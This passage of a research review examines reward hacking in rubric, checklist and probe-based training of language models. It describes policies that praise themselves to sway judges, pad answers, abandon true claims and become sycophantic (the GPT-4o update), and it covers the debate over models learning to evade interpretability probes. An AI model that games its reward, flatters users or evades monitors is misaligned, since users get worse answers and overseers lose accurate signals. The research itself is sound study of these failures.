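| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

In the most informative comparison, which used the same judge throughout, training lowered the score on every benchmark without checklists and raised it on every benchmark with them. The programs explain only part of this difference, because training with checklists but no programs still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

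The paper's title overstates the results in its table. Skywork's reward model did better than the checklists on both benchmarks of general conversation, though correcting for length cuts its AlpacaEval lead from 8.6 to 4.4 points. The checklists' advantage is on benchmarks that, like their reward, measure how many stated requirements an answer meets. IFEval is the most independent of the five benchmarks because programs check the answers, but the gain there is only 1.3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on it are probably noise. When training started from the base model, which had no instruction tuning, checklists did worse on FollowBench than ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations (51.7 against 55.8).

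The checklist reward also ranked fixed pairs less accurately than Skywork's. On the difficult conversations in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it chose the better response 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.9 per cent for Skywork's. This is another reason not to judge edits to reward models only by their accuracy on pairs.

In early experiments, some policies exploited the checklists by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding one requirement to every checklist, at the highest possible weight. Under this requirement, a response must be direct, contain no excessive or irrelevant material, and use a tone that suits the request.

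### Probes that score corrections

The most detailed evidence comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which covers a much narrower task. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers and to fix the ones it made. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. They expected the model's activations to contain information about which claims were doubtful, even when the model stated them confidently.

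To get labels, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts up to four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every checkable claim and looked each one up twice with web search, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both attempts agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 23 per cent were unsupported. The researchers then trained two probes to reproduce the extraction and the verdicts from Gemma's activations. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

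When that estimate reaches 0.7, the policy receives the claim again in a separate prompt and writes a sentence or two maintaining, retracting or correcting it. When Gemini graded the original Gemma's attempts on false claims, only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, although 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right thing. Two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, learned to predict these grades, and their predictions became the reward.

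During training, the reward probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text, rather than on the policy's own activations. Because training doesn't change the copy, the policy can raise its score only by changing what it writes. It might still learn wording that the probes score too highly, which is a risk with any reward model.

The probe's score counts only if the text passes several checks by the original Gemma. An unreadable correction gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0. The reward for a retraction is capped at 0.65, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, and falls further when retractions exceed 40 per cent of the total. A KL penalty discourages other changes in the model's behaviour.

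After 60 steps, the policy successfully retracted about 50 per cent of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13 per cent, while the share it corrected fell from 4 to 3 per cent. It started with retraction, the easier way to earn reward, as the effort-budget model predicts. By the end of training at step 360, it corrected 16 per cent and retracted 36 per cent. The last adjustment, the falling reward for retractions, is the most likely reason for the shift.

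### Where the 58 per cent comes from

After training, the policy writes 32 versions of each repair and the reward probes pick one. The system inserts it into the answer, and the policy continues writing. Prasad and colleagues report that this whole system reduced hallucinations (false claims) by 58 per cent. Their detailed results, averaged over three runs, allow a calculation per answer.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
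|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with repairs inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After allowing for the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

The policy alone accounts for only 10 points. The largest part comes from placing repairs in the text. Once they are there, the policy makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The last row subtracts the 3.1 false claims per answer that the policy fixed or withdrew, and adds the 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed.

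Some of this improvement comes from the monitoring system and needs no training. With the same probes and inserted repairs, the original model made 31 per cent fewer false claims. The trained policy made 57 per cent fewer under the same conditions, with one version of each repair instead of 32, so training on the reward added about 26 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded repairs reduced false claims by 39 per cent in a single run, so reinforcement learning achieved more than imitation.

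### Checking for shortcuts

The trained policy made about as many claims per answer as the original model (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not avoid false claims by making fewer claims. With repairs inserted, the number of claims fell to 59.1, but the share that were false fell much more, from about 28 to 16 per cent. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer in 50.9 per cent. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

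However, the claim count of 63.4 and the preference test used answers without inserted repairs, so they support the 10-point gain from the policy but don't measure the quality of the answers behind the other 48 points. Prasad and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of answers with inserted repairs went badly wrong. In one, the policy corrected a detail of the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, later wrote that it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

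The policy did learn one undesirable habit, which was to abandon true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. The reward favoured corrections and retractions, so the policy had no incentive to defend these claims. The original model kept between 29 and 44 per cent of them, and the trained policy kept almost none. This affects the total only slightly because the probes flag about one true claim per answer, but it would be a serious fault with a less accurate monitor.

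A larger limitation is that Gemini supplied the labels for all four probes, graded the final answers with the same prompts and search tools, and judged the preference test. The test prompts were new, but a false claim that Gemini tends to accept would count as true both in training and in the results. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this concern, and a second grader with different errors would reduce it further.

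### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Goodfire would like to use interpretability in training much more widely. Its *intentional design* compares training to an expensive lottery ticket, because developers choose the data and the objective but learn only afterwards, and only roughly, what effects they had. Interpreting the model during training would let developers adjust it earlier. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, describes the aim as controlling what models learn and how they generalise.

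The other advantage of probes is their lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with probes, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that it would have cost $344,000 using Gemini with web search. Probes also give developers a specific target, such as whether a correction fixed the error, whereas a general preference score combines this with everything else people like.

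Critics worry about losing a way to check the model. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the practice an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers use a probe to detect bad reasoning and penalise whatever it detects, training may remove the reasoning, or only the signs of it that the probe can read. In the second case the developers are worse off, because the problem remains and the probe no longer detects it. On this view, any interpretability method eventually degrades if training optimises against it. The post expresses less certainty about another Goodfire proposal, which would split each training update into meaningful components and let developers choose which to apply.

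*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for studying this kind of training, but not for using it in the most advanced models. Its author doesn't know whether such use would be beneficial on balance, but thinks it could help safety a great deal and that refusing to find out would be a mistake. The author also sees little immediate danger, since the technique would be very awkward to add to the systems that now train those models. One reply to *goodfire and training on interpretability* accepts that some ways of connecting interpretability to a reward make matters worse, and calls for a theory that would distinguish them from the good ones.

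*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model can learn to avoid a probe while keeping the behaviour the probe should detect, which supports the critics' concern. But the same experiments are also evidence against a complete ban. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, models became less harmful and more honest, and a newly trained probe could still detect both properties. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the training method determined whether a probe remained useful, but could not determine whether the successful method had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output.

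Much of the disagreement is about whether developers will later need the same signal as a check. Prasad and colleagues never rewarded the policy for keeping its claims below the monitoring probes' threshold. They did optimise against the reward probes, so after training they retested those probes on the policy's own activations. The reward probes chose successful repairs about as often as they did when applied to the frozen copy's activations. This is reassuring for this task and amount of training, though the researchers say that further optimisation might change the result.

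### Conditions behind the successes

The experiments share several features that might explain why they worked.

| Experiment | Scorer | Target | Amount of optimisation | Protection against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | fixed regression on named features | general preference | best of up to 256 answers | features for faults such as repetition |
| Gunjal and colleagues | fixed judge | one rubric per prompt | 300 steps | criteria for common mistakes |
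| Viswanathan and colleagues | fixed judge and programs | one checklist per prompt | two passes over fixed pairs | a requirement to answer directly |
| Prasad and colleagues | probes on a frozen copy | one kind of error | 360 steps | checks for readability and detail, KL penalty |

A frozen scorer can't explain the improvement by itself, because the judges in the unsuccessful rubric runs were frozen too. Short training is a more plausible explanation. In the medical run with a weak judge, the panel's score stopped improving at around step 250, shortly before the step at which Gunjal and colleagues ended their training. Their run might have shown the same decline if it had been longer. But steps are a poor unit for comparing experiments. Prasad and colleagues sampled 32,768 repairs per step, nearly 12 million in total, and the share of errors that the policy fixed was still rising at the end.

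Their narrow target probably helped. A reader mostly wants a correction to replace a false date with the true one, and Gemini could look up the answer. A medical rubric has to capture everything that makes advice good, so an answer is more likely to meet the criteria and still disappoint the reader.

The case for extra quality terms is mixed. Viswanathan and colleagues added such terms after seeing a policy exploit the checklists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining rubric rewards with checks of the final answer did better than either alone. But Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2 per cent, with and without criteria for common mistakes. They suspect that their automatically written criteria failed to anticipate the mistakes that mattered.

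Outside information may matter as much as any of these conditions. The best machine-written rubrics drew on reference answers, and the probes learned from labels that Gemini had checked on the web. Without such labels, the original Gemma judged its own repairs poorly. When the system used the attempt that Gemma rated best out of 256 for each repair, it fixed or properly retracted 22 per cent of the false claims that the probes had caught, compared with 34 per cent when the reward probes chose. In an earlier version of the experiment, Prasad and colleagues trained a policy on Gemma's own ratings, and the policy made more false claims than before.

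## Observations of deployed systems and of people scored by known features

Developers who train models for general use have also seen policies exploit reward flaws that nobody planted. Their reports describe the behaviour and the fix but seldom measure either. Studies of people who respond to automated scores are a useful comparison, because people can read an explanation of a score and decide how to respond.

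### Praise written for the judge

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They built more than 10,000 rubrics and used about 5,000 training examples. In early runs that focused on a few capabilities, the reward rose sharply without the answers really improving. The researchers sorted the answers with abnormally high rewards into recurring patterns. They then built a filter for opening sentences that compliment the user's question and for praise of the answer itself, such as a note calling it comprehensive and well structured.

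The filter would catch "This is a great question" but not "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because the second sentence praises the subject, not the question. An answer that opens by praising the question or that praises itself gets a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. A small deduction might not have been enough, because if self-praise raises the judge's score by 0.2 and the deduction is 0.1, the policy still gains 0.1. The drawback is that a good answer that opens with a harmless compliment also gets zero. Huang and colleagues call the filter deterministic, but the version they print is a prompt for a language model, which can make mistakes.

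Training was more stable and could run for longer with the filter in place. Huang and colleagues give no figures for how common the two habits were before or after, and don't report whether other exploits replaced them.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built RewardExplainer, describe almost the same behaviour in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early runs, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. Self-praise, which CHERRL's designers rewarded on purpose, can therefore also earn reward from an ordinary judge.

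A remark like this can raise an all-or-nothing reward by more than it raises one that gives partial credit. Suppose an answer meets six of seven equally weighted criteria and the remark persuades the judge to accept the seventh. The partial-credit reward rises from 0.86 to 1, while the all-or-nothing reward rises from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. Because the reward is all-or-nothing, a response that fails either criterion scores zero, so these criteria work like Huang and colleagues' filter.

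Two examples show what the changes prevented. In one, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the policy follows each joke with a note on the requirements it meets, then revises one joke and prints the whole set again. In the other, a parent wants a party invitation in the voice of a dragon, with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge writes the invitation, counts its exclamation marks and rewrites the text repeatedly. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge writes one clean invitation that is much easier to use, but it doesn't follow the instruction because it contains ten exclamation marks.

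He et al. write that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this only with a qualitative comparison. They have better evidence that training helped overall. The share of test answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent, as graded by o3-mini, an OpenAI model that was not used in the training. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the score barely changed (89.9 to 90.0), though it had little room to rise.

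Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a model with 4 billion parameters on some of the same prompts. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the average answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The experimenters used those 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint, which probably exaggerates the gain, but padding clearly didn't produce it. These prompts often set limits on length and format, so extra text can lose points, whereas under the medical rubrics it mostly gained them.

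### What a style rubric leaves out

Some effects of rubric training are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues wanted their model to sound less like an AI, and one of their rubrics describes a plain narrative style. It rewards specific sensory details and a natural voice and treats any hint of artificiality as a serious failure, but it has no criterion for whether a story is true.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the result with the question "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The starting model replies that it has no such experiences and offers to help the user think about theirs. The trained model describes the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. They present this as successful control of style, which it may be if the answer is read as fiction. But a user who asked sincerely would get an invented memory, and the answer would lose no points for it under the rubric.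 The answer also calls the narrator's body "a symphony of ache", which does not meet the rubric's criterion of simple language.

They measured a related effect, which they call the "seesaw". A model trained only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following benchmarks. Another, trained only on instruction-following rubrics, lost 2.2 points on a benchmark of emotional intelligence. The economic models of omitted qualities would predict this, though interference between tasks could also produce it without any exploitation of a judge. Training in two stages reduced the conflict. The final model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, though it lost 1.9 points on IFEval.

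### When users approved of a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic (eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

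The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

Changing the relative weights of two signals can reverse an incentive even if the scores from each signal stay the same. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.3 points and raises its predicted user approval by 0.5 points. If the main reward has 90 per cent of the weight and predicted approval has the rest, flattery lowers the total by 0.22. If the main reward's share falls to 60 per cent, flattery raises the total by 0.02.

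OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive response from users. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

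This is good evidence that approval can diverge from quality at a very large scale, at least as OpenAI later judged quality. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and didn't report what happens when the new reward signal is added or removed on its own. OpenAI also gave no figures for how often the model was sycophantic or how much users preferred it.

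A thumbs-up also comes without reasons, so OpenAI was not training on an explanation of the reward. A faithful explanation of the ratings might have shown that agreeing with users increased their approval, which would have been a useful warning.

### Votes for length and formatting

Chatbot Arena shows people answers from two models and asks them to vote for the better one. It ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind that underlies the standard loss for reward models. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to the calculation:

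$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

The coefficients $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ contains the effect of each difference on the vote. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The entry in $z$ for length is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. If the coefficient for length were 1 and the models were equally strong, the longer answer would win 50.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 58 per cent in the second.

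The adjustment moved two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading ones and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to classify how positive each chatbot sounded. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick lost places after the adjustment, and Claude 3.7 gained some. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The value of a tone therefore depends on the request, but a single coefficient averages over all requests.

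These analyses show that voters tend to choose answers with certain features. They don't show reward hacking, because nobody in these analyses trained a policy on the votes or checked whether developers had increased those features to win them. The preference may also be partly justified. Li and colleagues point out that an answer may be both longer and better because it sets out its reasoning, so adjusting for length could remove some real quality from the score. They describe the analysis as observational and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

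### People who can see the weights

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) recruited 100 adults online and told them that an AI system predicts college admissions. Unlike a policy in ordinary rubric training, each participant saw the system's true feature weights, which were shown in a bar chart. Each participant advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation.

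About half of the participants saw two features (the résumé and the cover letter), and the others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The features' weights were either similar or very unequal. The first four hours spent on any feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each.

Suppose the résumé has a weight of 0.75 and the cover letter 0.25. The best plan spends eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter, for a gain of 25 points. Putting all ten hours into the résumé gains 24, and splitting them equally gains 22.5. Someone who knows the weights can work this out, but most participants who faced unequal weights did not find the best plan.

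| Features and weights | Best plan | All hours on one feature | Other plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important feature, by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. With four unequally weighted features, 18 of 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. Some may have misjudged the weights, and others may have disliked leaving a feature untouched.

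The experiment measures how well people respond to a faithful explanation. It doesn't measure cheating, since all the options were ordinary preparation. It also didn't measure whether the applicants became better candidates. Everyone saw the weights, so it can't show how much the explanation changed their behaviour. Participants spent only about five and a half minutes on the survey, and real applicants might take more care.

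Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that such mistakes can help or harm the organisation that sets the score. They help when they keep unqualified people below the threshold, but qualified people may miss it too. When the reward is flawed, spreading effort too widely offers some protection. In the effort-budget example, a person who put some work into every feature would keep some correctness, while a policy that maximised the score would keep none.

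### Essays written to mislead a scorer

Other studies tested deliberate deception. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) examined e-rater, an automated scorer for essays in the Graduate Record Examinations, a test for admission to postgraduate study. Writing specialists composed essays intended to mislead it. They got higher scores than human readers would give, but did not succeed in getting scores that were too low. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater could fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only scorer in an important test.

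The direction of the errors matters for training because a policy benefits from scores that are too high. But these writers were trying to fool the system, so we can't tell from their success how often ordinary candidates fool it or how much they gain.

Powers and colleagues reported in a 2014 chapter that later versions of e-rater flag essays of this kind. Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, built a program that produces incoherent essays containing the features such systems count, and several scorers gave them high marks. Researchers at the test's developer then added a warning that detects the program's essays. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman objects that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could run the program during an exam. He had built it to show that students could insert the same features into their own essays. A detector for the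 program's output might miss those essays, just as a filter for two kinds of self-praise might miss a third.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The specialists set out to mislead e-rater, but a policy can mislead its scorer without intending to. He et al. write that their model praised itself "to mislead" the judge, but a few chance examples of self-praise that earned extra reward are enough to explain the habit.

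A policy also searches far more widely than a person. Each participant in the college study submitted one plan and received no score to learn from, whereas the Goodfire experiment on false claims sampled nearly 12 million repairs and scored them as it went. A person who misreads a bar chart may never find the feature that would raise their score most, but a policy can find it by trial and error without reading the chart. Among nearly 12 million samples, an exploit that appears in one answer in ten thousand would turn up about 1,200 times.

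People may also choose not to use an exploit they understand. A student who knows that a scorer rewards long words may still refuse to hand in nonsense, out of pride or fear of a human reader. Any restraint in a policy has to come from its earlier training, the KL penalty or the reward itself.

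## Controlled trials of countermeasures during training

A policy trained for long enough tends to find whatever its reward scores too highly, so developers have tried changing the reward first. Stronger judges, early stopping, edits inside the reward model and criteria added by hand all help to some extent. Other trials changed how the reward combines its criteria, which criteria it contains, or the information given to the scorer. Several of these changes improved the trained policy, but where researchers tracked a decline in quality, the changes reduced it without stopping it.

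### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric usually stays the same throughout training, and many of its criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can collect that credit on every prompt at every step. *Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy, which is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at each step:

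$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The mask $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if it drops out, and at least three criteria always stay. The judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

The fever rubric has four criteria, so dropping a quarter of them removes one. The table shows how that changes the rewards for the long answer, which dangerously advises waiting, and the short answer, which refers the parent to a doctor.

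| Dropped criterion | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26/36 = 0.72 | 18/36 = 0.50 |
| Names possible causes | 18/28 = 0.64 | 18/28 = 0.64 |
| Lists warning signs | 16/26 = 0.62 | 18/26 = 0.69 |
| Addresses when to see a doctor | 18/28 = 0.64 | 10/28 = 0.36 |
| Advises seeing a doctor at once | 26/26 = 1.00 | 8/26 = 0.31 |

With the full rubric, the long answer always wins. With one criterion missing, it wins under two of the four masks, ties under one and loses under one. If the GRPO group contains only these two answers, the winner's advantage is 1 and the loser's is −1, so the long answer's average advantage falls from 1 to 0.25. Training still favours the long, dangerous answer, but less consistently.

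Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies an answer's average advantage by $1-f$ and adds noise. If masks drop each criterion independently, the variance of that noise is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the gap between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points. One owes its lead to a single criterion with a weight of 10, the other to five criteria with a weight of 2 each, and every $\delta_k$ is 1. The sum is 100 for the first answer and 20 for the second. The policy should therefore learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

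All answers to a prompt have to share one mask. Otherwise, two identical copies of the long answer could score 1.00 and 0.62 because they were scored on different criteria, and the update would favour one copy for no reason. A shared mask also makes the denominator the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards.

### How much of the decline dropout prevented

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, and the 368 science questions came from ResearchQA, which asks about scholarly research. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much, so it graded only these periodic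 tests.

In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the reference score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while the judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. The table shows the average reference score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Test | Policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
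|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, with gains of up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The policies received almost the same reward on the full training rubrics as they did without dropout, so dropout didn't work simply by slowing their learning. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected fell from 37 per cent to about 30.

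Dropout reduced the decline, but most of it remained. In the same science runs, the reference score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, by 18.0 with 30 per cent of the criteria dropped and by 16.4 with 50 per cent. Choosing the right checkpoint mattered more, since the policy trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its best, 10 points above the late average of the better dropout run. Dropout is therefore mainly useful when developers can't tell when to stop training.

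Nearly every setting had only one training run. An exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half of its criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and a second scored 23.1, slightly below the untreated policy. Chance can therefore produce differences as large as the biggest medical gain. The largest science gains are about twice that size, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

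The same caution applies to smaller differences between methods. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a score of 27.7, half a point below no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, scored 27.0. The researchers suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit, but they used a simplified version of POW3R and ran it once.

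### Dropping similar criteria together

Rubrics often include several criteria for the same requirement. In one medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get an elbow injury, three of the 16 criteria concern how rare the injury becomes after the age of five. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, all $r$ copies of a requirement drop out at once with probability $f^r$. For three copies and $f = 0.5$, that happens 12.5 per cent of the time, so a policy that exploits the requirement still earns something for it the other 87.5 per cent of the time.

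Block dropout removes the copies together, which raises the figure to 50 per cent. A separate model first measures how similar the criteria's wording is, and criteria whose similarity is above a threshold go into the same block. In all six combinations of subject and policy size, block dropout gave a late reference score 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout did.

The 2.8-point lead comes from the medical setting with repeated runs and compares only the later run of each method. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout led by 26.2 to 25.1. When each method's two runs are averaged, block dropout leads by less than one point. The consistent direction of the results across the six combinations is better evidence than any single difference.

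Neither kind of dropout can reward a quality that no criterion mentions. Neither corrects the judge's mistakes, because a judge that wrongly marks a criterion as met will do so again whenever that criterion is present.

### When the total rises and one dimension falls

Another approach starts from the observation that a rubric's total score can hide opposite changes in its parts. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary rubric training, the total kept rising while communication style stagnated and scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily. The policy was satisfying more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material.

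The total score can rise even as conciseness falls, because it is a weighted average of the dimensions and those with many heavily weighted criteria dominate it. Suppose factual criteria have 80 per cent of the weight and conciseness has 20 per cent. Adding facts until the factual score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.24 to the total, while losing all credit for conciseness subtracts at most 0.20.

Xia and colleagues' remedy makes answers compete within each dimension separately. For answer $i$ and dimension $d$, it subtracts the group's mean score $\mu_d$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_d$, and then averages over the $D$ dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers:

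$$R_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

The table applies this to four invented answers with the weights from the example.

| Answer | Facts | Conciseness | Weighted total | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.29 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | −1.00 |

B has the higher weighted total, but A has the higher balanced score. Standardising scores within each dimension is essential. When Xia and colleagues averaged the raw dimension scores equally, the Arena-Hard score late in training fell 2.65 points below that of ordinary rubric training, because dimensions whose scores varied widely dominated the average.

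Standardising can make a small judging error count as much as a large difference in quality when the answers otherwise score the same, as in GRPO. It also discards the weights between dimensions, so a rubric writer's decision to weight urgent medical advice above style is lost if the two fall in different dimensions.

Xia and colleagues compared the balanced score with both levels of dropout, using Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge. The table shows average scores between steps 400 and 600.

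| Reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (science) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric total | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% of criteria dropped | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% of criteria dropped | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing did better than dropout on chat and science and about as well on medicine, where the weights were already more even. This supports the idea that imbalance was the problem. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't depend on a judge, but the test has only 198 questions, so the 9-point gain over ordinary training is about 18 more correct answers.

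These runs had less decline to prevent. On ResearchQA, ordinary training peaked at 80.0 and averaged 79.6 late in training, whereas the policy of the same size in the dropout experiments fell from 63.2 to an average of 41.6. The two teams used different training judges and test procedures, so the difference has no single obvious cause. For science, at least, the balanced score seems to have produced a better policy throughout, not only a slower decline.

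It also didn't stop answers from growing. On Arena-Hard, they were 13 per cent shorter at step 600 than under ordinary training, but between steps 400 and 600 they grew by 37 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under the ordinary reward.

### Filling gaps with a general preference score

Balancing can't help with a dimension the rubric omits, and a typical rubric in these data covers only two to five dimensions. Xia and colleagues therefore added the score of a general reward model fitted to human preferences. Much of that score repeats what the rubric already measures, so they kept only the part that the rubric's dimensions don't predict.

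Suppose there is one rubric dimension, and its standardised scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the standardised preference scores. An answer one standard deviation above average on the rubric should then be 0.6 above average on preference. If it is actually 1.4 above, the surplus is 0.8. Dividing by $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$ returns the surplus to the standard scale, giving 1. An answer with the same rubric score but a preference score of 0.2 gets −0.5. The method averages this rescaled surplus with the rubric dimensions, after also removing the overlap among those dimensions.

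On Arena-Hard, this reward averaged 79.6 late in training. Adding the two scores gave 78.1, and the preference score without a rubric gave 77.1. Most of the improvement over the balanced rubric's 72.5 therefore came from using the preference model. Arena-Hard also measures an AI judge's general preferences, which may resemble those of the reward model. Xia and colleagues tested the combination only on chat, because they had no suitable preference models for science or medicine.

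The surplus is, by design, the part of the reward that the rubric cannot explain. It may include credit for qualities the rubric missed, such as a sensible order of points, but it may also include a bias toward length or formatting. The developer can no longer see directly which one the policy is learning to satisfy.

### Making criteria hold together

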